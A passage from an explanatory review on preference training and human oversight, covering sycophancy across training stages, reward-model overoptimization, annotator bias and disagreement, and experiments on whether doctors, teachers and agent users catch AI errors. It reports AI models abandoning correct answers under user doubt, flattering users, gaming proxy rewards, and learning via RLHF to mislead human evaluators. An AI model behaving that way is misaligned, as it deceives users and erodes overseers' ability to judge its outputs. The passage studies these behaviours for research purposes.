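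Human preferences may still have mattered more than these numbers suggest, because frontier chatbots that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the supervised examples. The preference stages are also an imperfect test of what human annotators contribute. Tülu 3, for example, relied mainly on GPT-4o, not people, to rate the answers.

How often a model changes its answer can mislead as well, because a model that is surer of itself will change its answer less often even if users influence it just as much. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated the two effects in 13 saved models from five families. For a multiple-choice question, they defined

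gap = ln P(model's own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 70% and the suggested wrong one 10%. The gap is ln 7, or about 1.9. If further training changes these probabilities to 95% and 1%, the gap grows to about 4.6. A push of 3 would change the base model's answer but not the further-trained model's.

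Training after the base stage multiplied the models' leads by about 2 to 20, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few points. The finished models therefore changed their answers less often when a question came with a wrong suggestion, although the suggestion did not necessarily influence them less. The larger lead also makes a model less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user suggests the right one.

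Claims in the question already influenced base models' answers, and a professor's claims did so more than an unreliable stranger's. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of OLMo-2 in which suggested answers began to influence the model within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. However, base models mostly kept their correct answers when Yao and colleagues responded, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The finished models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

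This behaviour was present after supervised training. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues likewise found a decrease in Tülu 3 and an increase in OLMo 3. The studies disagree about base models, which gave up most of their correct answers in Yang and colleagues' test. This is probably because the users in that test offered arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' user only expressed doubt. Both studies used fairly small models, and Yao and colleagues measured only the letter a model chose, without letting it reason first.

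### What annotators reward

To find out what human comparisons encourage, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 of them from the dataset that Li and colleagues later used. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then predicted people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, taking answer A's lead in reward over answer B to be

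Σ αᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in new comparisons, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, with other features held equal. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 points, from 50% to 56%. The amplification theorem explains how strong training could enlarge such a small preference. But annotators also preferred truthful answers, so the two features can have opposing effects on the model.

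That may be why stronger optimisation had mixed effects in the same study. When the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot, picked the best of up to 32 drafts, the chosen answers agreed less often with a user's mistaken belief. But during reinforcement learning with that reward model, the chatbot became more likely to praise work because the user liked it, and to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem.

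Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either endorsed or corrected them. The reward model preferred a persuasive endorsement to a short correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the endorsements, because they were the best of 4,096 drafts and the corrections gave no reasons. When the corrections explained the user's mistake, the reward model usually preferred them, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access to look up the facts, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

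A better reward model could have avoided many of the sycophantic answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers drew 4,096 drafts from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic draft about 75% of the time, while a perfect reward model would have had to do so only about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic draft even though a truthful one was available. It selected somewhat fewer sycophantic drafts when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation it was given.

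### When the reward rises and quality falls

A model's reward can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this happens with RLHF, with DPO and when a reward model selects among drafts. Measuring the problem with human raters is expensive because it takes many new judgements at every stage of training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of annotators. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. They then optimised a chatbot for a proxy's score alone and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

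Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the chatbot's starting point. With a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold score was close to

best of N drafts: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The first curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, d = a/b. The second curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

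Choosing the best of N drafts moves a chatbot slowly along its curve, because the divergence is only ln N − (N − 1)/N. If the peak came at 1,000 drafts, losing the entire gain would take about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced. In these experiments, a penalty on the divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

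Simple random error in the proxy would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. Selecting for higher scores still improves quality, but only half as much as the scores suggest. As Gao and colleagues point out, a falling gold score means that the noise had a different distribution or that something other than noise caused the fall, such as a systematic error that training can exploit.

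Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with newer models, including a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If this pattern continued, it would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to improve on the result at 300,000 by as much as that result improved on the one at 600. The pattern still held, with a slightly looser fit, when a third of the labels were reversed at random.

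Overoptimization also affects DPO, which does not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the curve's decline.

All these experiments use a fixed model as the judge, so they measure how badly a proxy can imitate the judge but not the judge's own mistakes. When the judges are people, those mistakes may increase during training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that evaluators judged a model's answers less accurately after it had trained on a reward that imitated human approval. The evaluators also approved more of its answers, although hardly more were correct.

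### Which properties have improved

Preference training has most clearly improved how much people would like a model's answers, including those to unfamiliar requests. Li and colleagues' models also appeared to get better at recognizing wrong actions, though they may only have become more likely to say yes. The evidence that preference training improves truthfulness is much weaker. Li and colleagues' models became less accurate, mostly before training on preference comparisons began, and that training did not make up the loss. Protection of private details got worse mainly during the preference stage, and RLHF made answers less varied.

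Sycophancy rose in some models after preference training and fell in others, so developers have to test each model before and after this stage to learn the effect. Annotators can easily see that an answer is rude or ignores the request, but they are less reliable when a persuasive answer contains an error they would have to look up.

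## Studies of annotators and their disagreements

An average preference can hide large differences between annotators. Training experiments mostly take annotators' judgements as given, so other researchers have studied those judgements by comparing them with known facts, with annotators' beliefs and with one another.

### Whether a model learns the task or the annotator

A small group of people often writes most of a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models learn those people's habits. They trained BERT on three datasets written by crowd workers. OpenBookQA has 5,457 science questions by 84 people, CommonsenseQA has about 11,000 questions by 132 people, and MNLI has about 400,000 natural language inference examples by 380 people.

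The researchers picked five people who had written few examples, used all their work as the test set and trained the model on everyone else's. They compared the result with accuracy on a random test set of the same size, whose writers could also appear in the training data. They did this for five different groups of five people.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy on unseen annotators, range over five groups | Mean change |
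|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −23.3 to −12.4 points | −16.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5 to +6.5 points | −1.1 |
| MNLI | −4.6 to +2.5 points | −0.8 |

Only OpenBookQA showed a consistent drop, with accuracy falling for all five groups. Its test sets had about 44 to 131 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise.

Geva and colleagues tested whether new annotators had simply written harder questions. They held out the work of each dataset's most productive annotators, one at a time, and then moved 10% to 30% of that annotator's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep the total the same. Accuracy on the annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in the two question-answering datasets, which would be surprising if the questions were just hard. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which is much larger and depends less on a few annotators.

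BERT could also often identify the writer of a CommonsenseQA question, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive writers. A model can therefore do well on a random test split by relying on patterns that new users won't reproduce, just as it can by relying on background shortcuts. The annotators in these datasets wrote whole sentences. People who only choose between labels probably leave fewer personal traces, though their opinions still affect the labels.

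### Whose judgement a model learns

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how annotators' beliefs affect their ratings of offensive language. In their first study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 social media posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing.

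People's beliefs were strongly related to how racist they rated the prejudiced posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, gave lower ratings (a correlation of −0.57), and that scale alone accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. People who thought hate speech was harmful gave higher ratings (0.53), and conservatives gave lower ones (−0.44).

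In the second study, which was closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people judging each post. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. In the first study, Black and white annotators did not differ measurably in how offensive they found such posts. A project that balanced its annotators by race alone could therefore still end up with a politically one-sided group.

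Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial system for detecting toxic comments. On the prejudiced posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers describe this comparison as a pilot. The result doesn't show that the people who labelled Perspective's training data held racist beliefs.

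People also differ in which chatbot answers they prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country, so using a separate set of annotators for each country would not resolve the disagreement.

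The researchers then scored 21 language models on the same two dimensions of values. In English, the models' answers clustered at the secular and individualist end and matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis excluded every case where a participant preferred an ordinary answer from a Llama model. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found a related pattern in content moderation. In profiles of language models built from three other datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

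### How a confident tone hides errors

Annotators can also misjudge plain facts in a predictable direction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves.

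| Tone of the answers | Share with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but crowd workers reported errors less than a third as often in the assertive answers. The cautious answers were usually shorter and made fewer claims, which may explain why they had fewer errors. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles, and they concede that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. Still, the small sample can't explain a gap between 2% and 25%.

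Annotators' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its details. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators answers that belonged to different questions. The annotators rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the question doesn't affect whether a statement is true.

Other annotators, who gave only an overall score, rated assertive answers higher (a correlation of 0.68). Good answers may sound more confident anyway, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. But a reward model trained on such scores could learn to reward confidence, and the crowd workers who looked for errors would have missed many of the resulting mistakes.

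### Whether strain changes a rater's judgement

A rater's beliefs are fairly stable, but their mood and attention can change during a shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They propose a way to test this idea but report no data from raters.

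Nobody has measured how many comparisons come from strained raters or how much strain changes their choices, but made-up values can illustrate the possible effect. If 20% of comparisons come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward gap of about 0.12. Training at β = 10, the strongest setting in the earlier sycophancy example, would then multiply the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3.

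Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters increasingly prefer comforting answers as they see more distressing material, but only the companies that collect preferences have the records to check it. Outsiders can test whether models give such answers much more often to prompts about trauma or loneliness than to neutral ones.

The planned pilot would put 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tülu 3. It would show whether software can measure the comforting style reliably, but not whether annotators' stress caused it. Tülu 3 is also poorly suited to studying human strain, since its preference ratings came mainly from GPT-4o. The effect of stress on style is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated, and the existing evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, whose work may be more distressing than comparing chatbot answers.

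### Disagreement as information

Developers often discard disagreement by keeping only the majority label. Suppose 7 of 10 annotators say that a blurred picture shows a cat and 3 say it shows a dog. The majority gives a hard label, which treats "cat" as 100% certain. A soft label keeps the split as 70% cat and 30% dog. If the model gives "cat" a probability of p, its loss on the soft label is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

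If 70% of annotators label a picture "cat" and the other 30% disagree, a model that gives "cat" a probability p has a loss of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p) when trained on those proportions. This loss is smallest at p = 0.7. A model that is 99% sure of "cat" has a loss of 1.39, compared with 0.61 for a model that is 70% sure. With the hard label, which records only the majority answer, the loss is −ln p. That is 0.01 for the first model and 0.36 for the second, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a picture that people find unclear.

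In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues tested soft labels on 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. They gathered 511,400 judgements, about 51 per picture, and trained eight types of image network on either the hard or the soft labels. On other CIFAR-10 pictures, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a set of less familiar pictures, in which gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%.

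Peterson and colleagues conclude that soft labels help more as the distribution shift grows. The drop in errors was larger in percentage points, but smaller as a share of all errors, at about 6% on the ordinary pictures and 4% on the unfamiliar ones. The benefit to the models' confidence is clearer, because networks trained on soft labels assigned much less confidence to their wrong answers and only slightly less to their right ones. Their loss fell by 38% on the unfamiliar pictures and 29% on the ordinary ones.

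The researchers also altered pictures slightly to make the networks fail. Against a simple one-step attack, soft labels improved accuracy for five of the eight networks, in one case from 24% to 35%, and slightly reduced it for two. Soft labels gave little protection against a stronger attack that adjusted each picture repeatedly, which cut accuracy to 1%, compared with 0% for hard labels.

Part of the benefit may come from general knowledge about the classes, such as the fact that people confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks. For at least two of the networks, giving every picture in a class the same averaged soft label produced a lower loss on new photographs than using each picture's own label. These averages need fewer judgements per picture. Developers who want individual soft labels could save money by collecting extra judgements only for unclear pictures, since about 30%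 of the pictures accounted for most of the disagreement.

### Three ways to combine judgements

A soft label records how many people disagreed, but not who they were. If five annotators object to swearing but not to a racist joke, and five others object to the joke but not to swearing, both kinds of post get the same 50–50 soft label. Developers can preserve the difference by modeling each annotator separately. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one shared network processes the text and a small extra component for each annotator predicts that person's label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, scores predictions of soft labels and of individual annotators' labels as separate tasks.

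The best method depends on why people disagree.

| Reason for disagreement | Example | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional factual errors | One of three annotators mistakes a gull for a landbird | Majority vote | A mistake that most annotators share wins the vote |
| Ambiguous input | Seven of ten people see a cat in a blurred picture | Soft label | A few annotators give only a rough estimate of the split |
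| Different values | People disagree about whether advice on modest dress is sexist | A separate prediction for each annotator | Somebody still has to decide whose view to apply |

A soft label would be a poor choice for the gull, because it would train the model to be uncertain about a clear picture. None of the three methods would have corrected the kit fox labels, because the annotators shared a wrong definition. Correcting those labels requires an expert or a reliable reference.

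Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, compared all three methods on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The three methods had similar overall scores against the majority label. Soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators on comments they disagreed about, but further from them on comments where they all agreed. Neither soft labels nor separate predictions reliably identified which comments people would disagree about.

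Three annotators may be too few for soft labels to work well. A comment can then have only four possible splits, so a soft label of two-thirds could come from a population divided 55–45 or 80–20. Predicting each annotator's labels separately requires enough labels from each person, and it doesn't directly cover users who never labelled anything. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe one possible answer, called jury learning, in which developers explicitly choose whose views count by selecting a panel of modelled annotators and combining their predicted judgements.

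A model's ranking can also depend on how researchers test it. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in which the team that ranked first when scored against majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when scored against the full spread of annotators' labels.

Disagreement among annotators can also cause problems for reward models. *PrefMoE* (2026) increased the number of annotators from 10 to 100 on simulated movement tasks while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Results got worse for a single reward model, which had to fit conflicting preferences, but stayed about the same for a system that could send different preferences to different specialised parts.

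Developers can't tell from a 7–3 split alone why annotators disagreed, so they have to investigate. They could show annotators a sharper copy of the picture or ask for their reasons. If the sharper copy resolves the disagreement, the original picture was ambiguous. If annotators understand the case the same way and still disagree, a difference in values is more likely.

### Whether "bias" presumes a correct answer

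One objection to much of this research is that annotators can be biased only if there is a correct answer. The factual errors that Hosking and colleagues studied meet that condition, as do the kit foxes, but offensiveness may not. Sap and colleagues asked people for their own opinions and gave them no definition to apply, so finding a post inoffensive did not break the instructions. The researchers say that they use "bias" both for simple variation between annotators and for harmful patterns, such as treating African American English as toxic.

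As the objection says, a difference between two groups does not show which of them is biased. But developers who train a moderation system have to choose what it should detect, and they can measure bias against that choice. If the system is meant to flag posts that the people described in them would find demeaning, then annotators who systematically miss such posts are biased for that purpose. The same ratings might be accurate if the system were meant to predict the average adult's reaction. Developers should therefore state the aim before they measure bias. They cannot choose the aim by collecting more labels, because it is a decision about whose judgement should count.

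### Conditions for useful feedback

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with each group sharing working conditions. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation among real preference raters is unknown. Spreading the work over more, smaller groups would help, but it would not remove a bias that all the groups share.

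Checks against known answers have to test the skill the task needs. Hosking and colleagues' annotators passed more than 97% of checks in which one answer belonged to a different question, yet they missed most factual errors. Such checks identify people who aren't paying attention. A better test for fact-checkers would include confident, well-written answers with errors the developers already know about.

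Sap and colleagues' results are a reason to record annotators' relevant beliefs as well as their demographic groups. Even a representative group of annotators can't choose an answer it isn't shown. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%, and standard training methods then learned such preferences much better.

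Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test sets, and checking performance on new annotators during data collection. If a model's accuracy on a new annotator's examples is low but rises sharply after it trains on a few of them, the team should recruit more writers before collecting more examples from the existing ones.

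## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

However good its annotators are, a model will still get some outputs wrong in use. Human review should catch those errors. How well it works depends on three rates. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects) and f the false overturn rate (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes). The share of outputs that are wrong after review is

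e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The errors left after review are those the reviewer misses and those the reviewer adds. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions. The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 wrong decisions but introduces errors in 19 of the 950 correct ones. That leaves 49 errors, or 4.9%, only one fewer than without review.

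Review reduces the number of errors only if ec is larger than (1 − e)f. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they could wrongly change. The table shows results for the same reviewer, with a 40% catch rate, across four systems.

| AI's error rate | Error rate after review, if f is 2% | Highest f at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.6% | 10% |
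| 10% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

A reviewer who removes a third of the worst system's errors more than doubles the best system's errors. This comparison counts every error equally, but a missed tumour is usually worse than a needless second scan, so a hospital might reasonably accept a review that adds more errors than it removes.

It is also not enough for reviewers to think for themselves. On a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who ignores the AI and is right 80% of the time will catch 80% of the AI's errors but overturn 20% of its correct answers. If the AI was wrong 5% of the time, this review raises the error rate to 20%. To be useful, a reviewer needs some way to tell the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones.

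### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

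| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The catch rate, shown in the right-hand column, more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the errors. They also gave a wrong rating in 17.7% of the cases where the suggestion was right. If they behaved the same way when reviewing a system that was wrong 5% of the time, the final error rate would be about 19.5%. That figure is only an illustration, because radiologists would probably treat a system with so few errors differently.

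Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

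Doctors who saw error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors who saw some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the planted-error group. The planted-error group's averages include three cases without errors. If the errors harmed only the cases that contained them, the doctors' first choice was correct in about 62% of those cases.

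The trial had no group without AI, so the difference combines the effect of receiving misleading advice with the effect of not receiving the correct advice that the other group had for the same cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) separated these effects in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

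Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw the standard predictions with explanations than without AI, and 11.3 points less accurate when they saw biased predictions. At these rates, the gain from two to three cases with the standard model would offset the loss from one case with the biased model. Explanations of the biased predictions did not prevent this drop in accuracy, much as heat maps failed to make people reject faulty models in the experiments on diagnosis.

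The team behind the Pakistani trial then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the recommendation's accuracy from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers tested the two cues only together, so either could be responsible. The traffic light is also a form of AI help, so doctors who follow it may just be deferring to other models.

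Doctors can also trust an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two partly overlap. Radiologists may have deferred more in the mammogram experiment because the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct. Telling radiologists to be more sceptical could help in that situation but do harm in the one Agarwal and colleagues studied.

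### A system that gradually fails

Reviewers may also have to notice that a system they trusted has stopped working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign of trouble.

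Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58.3% of the errors. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and anyone who realised the advice was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing it.

Participants had the opposite problem in the first block. The AI was wrong 10% of the time, but participants who had its advice were wrong 18.5% of the time. To reach that figure, they must have overturned between about 9.5% of the AI's correct answers, if they caught none of its errors, and about 21%, if they caught all of them. They would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers in the first block and ignore all of them in the last.

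Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. Researchers often recommend this order because it makes people form their own view first. It did not help overall, and in the last block these participants did worse than those who saw the advice first (52.1% against 64.6%). The accuracy of their unaided first answers did not decline over the experiment, and from the second block onwards it was higher than their accuracy after seeing the advice.

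Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell across the blocks, although those answers were no less accurate. This confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

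The experiment was small, and the decline was much faster than in most real failures. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, and the last block is hard to interpret because the mismatched pictures may have confused participants as well as warned them. Doctors also normally know more about a patient than one recording shows. Still, a single reviewer sees too few cases to detect a modest fall in accuracy quickly. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers watch for such changes across many patients, for example by tracking how often the system reports a disease.

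### Whether the AI label makes a difference

People might fail to correct wrong advice from anyone, in which case "automation bias" would be a misleading name. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10 and read that either a colleague or an algorithm had given the score. The score was always wrong. The fair score was 8 in one version of the work and 2 in the other, which teachers could work out from a list that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. They then gave their own score.

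| Score shown | Label | Average distance from the fair score after review | Share of the three-point error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | Human | 1.38 | 54% |
| Too harsh | AI | 1.58 | 47% |
| Too lenient | Human | 1.93 | 36% |
| Too lenient | AI | 1.81 | 40% |

Teachers corrected harsh scores less when they believed that an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22% after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, while the unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. The AI label made no significant difference for lenient scores. That estimate is imprecise, but an analysis of all the teachers together confirmed that the label's effect depended on whether the score was too harsh or too lenient.

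The label mattered less than the wrong score itself. Teachers had all the information they needed to find the fair score, yet on average they removed only about a third to a half of the error, even when they thought a colleague had made it. Some of the remaining error may reflect their views on grading rather than a failure to notice it, because several teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account.

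It is unclear why harshness would make the AI label more persuasive. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness as competence. In the harsh condition, ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for 73% of the label's effect. However, teachers gave these ratings after choosing a score. They also rated human graders as more able than the AI in both conditions, so it is hard to see how they could have deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

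The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but schools should not assume that their most technically confident teachers will be their best reviewers.

### Whether planted errors exaggerate the problem

Trials with planted errors may overstate automation bias, because planted errors are usually more frequent than real ones and wrong information may mislead people whatever its source. The teacher experiment largely supports the second point, since most of the uncorrected error occurred whichever label was used. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) also supports it. Physicians received chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong, and wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI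 or a human expert. These results are a good reason not to treat the whole effect as specific to machines. But in a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors, a missed error harms the patient whatever its psychological cause.

The frequency of errors matters more for the size of the harm. In the first Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, and the share of correct first-choice diagnoses fell by 14.4 percentage points. If only 5% had been wrong and doctors had responded to each error in the same way, the fall would have been about 1.4 points. Headline results from such trials therefore can't predict how much accuracy a hospital would lose.

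When errors are rarer, each one is no easier to catch and may be harder. A doctor who has seen fifty correct recommendations in a row has much less reason to check the next one than a doctor who finds a mistake in every second recommendation. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore overstate the catch rate as well as the total harm. Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. Researchers choose planted errors to be clearly wrong, while a model's own mistakes may be more common in difficult cases, where the reviewer is also likely to be unsure.

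### Checking the work of an AI agent

Three experiments at Microsoft used mistakes that an AI agent had actually made instead of planted errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

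In the first experiment, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed but still did not get the right answer. The catch rate in the review formula counts only errors that are corrected, not those that are only noticed.

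Participants found the logs long and repetitive, so the second experiment tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text justified the answer with links to evidence, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Summary | Right judgements on wrong answers | Right judgements on correct answers |
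|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Each summary was tested on different tasks, with only two wrong answers, so the ranking could reflect the difficulty of the tasks. The participants' reasons are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price on one page, and a flowchart of the plan does not show that error.

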